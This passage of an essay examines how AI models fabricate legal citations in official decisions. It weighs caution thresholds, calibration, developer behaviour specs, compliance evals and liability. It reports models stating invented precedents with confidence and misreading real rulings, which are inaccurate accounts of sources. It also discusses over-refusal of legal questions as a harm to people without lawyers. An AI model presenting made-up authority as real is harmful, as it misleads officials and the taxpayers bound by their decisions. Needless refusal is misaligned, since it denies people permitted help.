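In Demir's results, whether a second model helps depends on *k*, the weight given to a wrong citation relative to an unnecessary review. At a *k* of 1, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone scored about 21 points per 100 questions, where lower is better, and accepting its answer only when a second model agreed scored about 22. At a *k* of 10, Gemini alone scored 187 and the pair scored 107. Judging by these figures, the second model is worth using once *k* is above about 1.1.

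Greater caution soon creates much more work for people. At a *k* of 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. An office might accept that workload for final decisions but not for everyday research.

An official decision probably justifies a higher *k* than a lawyer's early research, because it binds someone who did not choose the tool, often before any outsider has seen the citations. The presumption of regularity also makes the decision harder to challenge, and other officials may copy it. But a high *k* is not right for every official decision, because delay can hurt people, such as a parent who needs a restraining order quickly.

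Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool, not the vendor, should decide how cautious the tool is. This works less well for a tax office, because the taxpayer bears much of the harm from a wrong citation. The office could at least publish the threshold it uses and how often its tool cites something when no authority applies.

### When the confidence is wrong

The rule fails if *p* is badly calibrated. In Alrajeh's test, a threshold of 0.80 (a *k* of 4) would have stopped only about 9% of the fabricated citations. A higher threshold would have stopped more of them, but also many correct citations, since the models were almost as confident in the fabrications as in the correct citations.

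Training can improve calibration. Demir took Qwen3-8B, a small model that an office could run on its own computers, and trained it to match the probabilities from Jev, which was much better calibrated. The training took about 90 minutes on one graphics card and reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from about 50 percentage points to 2.5.

The small model was well calibrated but still chose a holding in 31% of the questions that had no right one. Demir also cites studies in which the calibration of such models shifted with the wording of a question, and in which Jev stayed confident without any relevant information. A tax office would therefore have to test a model's confidence on tax law before relying on a threshold.

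### What developers have promised

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. An invented precedent stated as fact in a tax order would fall in the last category. The document also calls for more caution when a mistake could do serious harm.

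One of its examples, about hashes, closely resembles the citation problem. A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so the model may give it from memory. For "gremlin", the model should say it is not sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. A landmark ruling is like the hash of "hello" and an ordinary trial court decision is like the hash of "gremlin", but a model can be equally confident about both.

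Under the same version, models should avoid percentages unless someone asks for them and use phrases such as "I think" instead. That suits conversation, but an office that wants to apply a threshold would have to request a number. The section on uncertainty is only a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction, which context can override. It is unclear whether a request for "three cases in support" would count as such context.

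According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the document clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on false premises could help when someone asks about a precedent that does not exist.

On 29 October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. Another, care, includes doing work that people can rely on and following professional norms, which in law include reading a case before citing it.

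The revision may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them broadly similar, and guidelines are still weak defaults. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they help little with difficult cases.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that its model, Claude, should acknowledge when it doesn't know something and express no more or less confidence than it has. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone it deals with. These rules do not cover persuasive essays or role play, because both sides know the text does not express Claude's own view.

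That exemption could cause trouble in legal drafting. Schwartz began by asking ChatGPT to argue for one side, an ordinary request for a lawyer. A one-sided argument does not mislead the lawyer who asked for it, but the lawyer still expects the cases it cites to exist, so the exemption should not cover citations. Anthropic's section on honesty does not discuss citations separately.

Developers also have reasons to reduce warnings, since users tend to find long disclaimers annoying. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce unnecessary "dead ends, caveats" and other phrasing that interrupts a conversation. This is another argument for putting a two-word mark on the citation instead of a long disclaimer.

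LexisNexis advertised citations free of hallucinations, but its tool still made errors. Decision models give probabilities, which an office could compare with its threshold. The cheapest one Demir tested cost about 1.2 cents per thousand questions, so price is no reason to skip a second check.

A model could also search a dedicated index of official statutes and rulings and cite what it finds. OpenAI introduced healthcare configurations of its models in November 2026 that can do this with medical evidence, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

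### Whether models comply

OpenAI has tested its models against its own Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short prompts covering 225 points in the document. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model they reported, 87%.

These figures are weak evidence about legal citations. There were fewer than three prompts per point on average, all describing simple everyday situations. The scores also do not give more weight to serious failures. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own, and got the highest score. The researchers compared the grading criteria with human judgments, which gives some protection against bias.

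*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how models should behave, again with automated grading. It found that compliance differed by up to 20% between developers.

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, says OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not fully reflect the October revision and was exploring new training methods. The web edition of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* also says that Claude may not always live up to the document, and that Anthropic will be open about the differences.

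A direct test of the eight behaviours might include a request for a precedent that does not exist, a proposed order containing one fake case, and a user who wrongly insists that a real case is fake. The legal tests of the past two years cover parts of this, and most of the models tested cited authorities far too readily.

### Objections

**Too much caution could hurt people without lawyers.** They made up 82% of those who submitted fictitious cases in the Canadian decisions that National counted. Many turn to chatbots because they cannot afford professional help. A lawyer can look up an unverified case in minutes, while someone without legal training may not know where to begin. An unnecessary review is therefore a greater burden for them, which lowers *k*, but a wrong citation can also get their claim dismissed, which raises it.

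A model that withholds a citation can still explain the general rule, suggest search terms and point to a free official database. OpenAI's 2025 document counts "This question is too hard for me" as a violation, and Anthropic says it might provide extra guidance where Claude is too conservative with legal advice. A model that refused every legal question would invent no cases, but it would leave users worse off than a careful model would.

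**Retrieval does not prevent misreadings.** Legal research tools with access to real rulings still report the opposite of what some of them held. Demir cites evidence that a model's prior knowledge can override the text in front of it. When Demir showed the strongest models only a case's citation, they picked the correct holding about three times in four, so they often remember a ruling well enough to answer without reading it.

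Showing the passage beside the claim makes a misreading easier to notice, and a second model can catch some of the misreadings that the reader misses. This only partly answers the objection, because someone still has to read the passage, and in a difficult area of law that person needs some training.

**Better models may lead people to check less.** Suppose a model gets ten citations in 100 wrong and a clerk checks 90% of all the citations. About one false citation gets through. If a better model gets two wrong but the clerk checks only 10%, the number rises to 1.8. It is unclear whether people behave this way as models improve, but automation bias makes it plausible.

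An office could measure how well its staff check citations by adding a few known false ones to drafts and counting how many they catch. The software would have to remove any they missed before someone signed the decision. Marking unverified citations would let staff focus on the ones most likely to be wrong, though they might then stop checking the others.

**A model cannot know that its user is an official.** OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 document that a model running inside another company's software cannot tell whether there is a separate user. An agency can solve this for its own tools by stating in the instructions that the output will go into official decisions. Such instructions would not have helped in the CorMedix case, where an intern used ChatGPT without permission.

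The document itself often gives a strong clue that it is meant to have official force, such as opening with "The petition is denied" or demanding payment under a named section. A law student drafting a mock judgment would get a few extra checks because it has the same wording, but this does little harm. A tax officer who asks only for cases on directors' loans gives no such clue, so the basic rules on lookups, quotations and missing authority have to apply to everyone.

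### The signer and the missing defendant

Courts have mostly held the person who signs responsible. Demir summarises California's *Noland* ruling as requiring lawyers to read and verify every authority they cite, whatever its source. The State Bar of California has proposed adding a duty to verify authorities to its professional rules.

Holding the signer responsible makes sense because the signer knows what the document is for and has the last chance to stop it. A lawyer who could blame the chatbot would have less reason to look anything up. The rule is also easy to apply because a court does not need to find out how the software works.

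National argues that courts are letting AI developers off. It says courts have fined lawyers and dismissed claims but have not asked "a single question" of the companies whose products invent law. The article counts 138 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious cases, with seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 by mid-April. It compares the line "AI can make mistakes" to fine print on a faulty product.

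The rising count may partly reflect wider use of chatbots, but the article is right that a developer, unlike any signer, can change how a model handles missing law for all its users at once. The developer also has far more information than a signer about how often the model gets citations wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports OpenAI's view that hallucinations will always be part of language models, so developers can hardly be surprised by the errors.

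Developers can answer that they warn users and cannot see what happens to a draft after someone copies it. If they had to pay for every false citation, they might make their models refuse legal questions, which would hurt the people without lawyers whom the article's argument is meant to protect. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says the company intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not revenue, though a court would probably care more about what the model did.

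A court could hold the signer responsible for relying on a case without reading it, and the developer responsible for a model that presented a case as real without looking it up, or presented words as a quotation from a text it had not retrieved. Holding both responsible would matter most when the injured person never used the chatbot, such as a taxpayer whose assessment rests on invented decisions.

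The signer's duty is also harder to enforce against officials. According to National, the newspaper La Presse reported in March 2026 that a Quebec Superior Court judge's own reasons appeared to contain fictitious citations. Nobody had established whether AI was responsible. Rules on court filings would not cover a judge's decision, and the losing party might have no remedy except an appeal.

Anyone bringing a claim against a developer would also have to prove which model produced the citation, and most entries on American lawyers in Charlotin's database do not identify the tool. Offices that record their staff's prompts and the model's answers could supply that proof, and the same records would show whether anyone had opened the sources.
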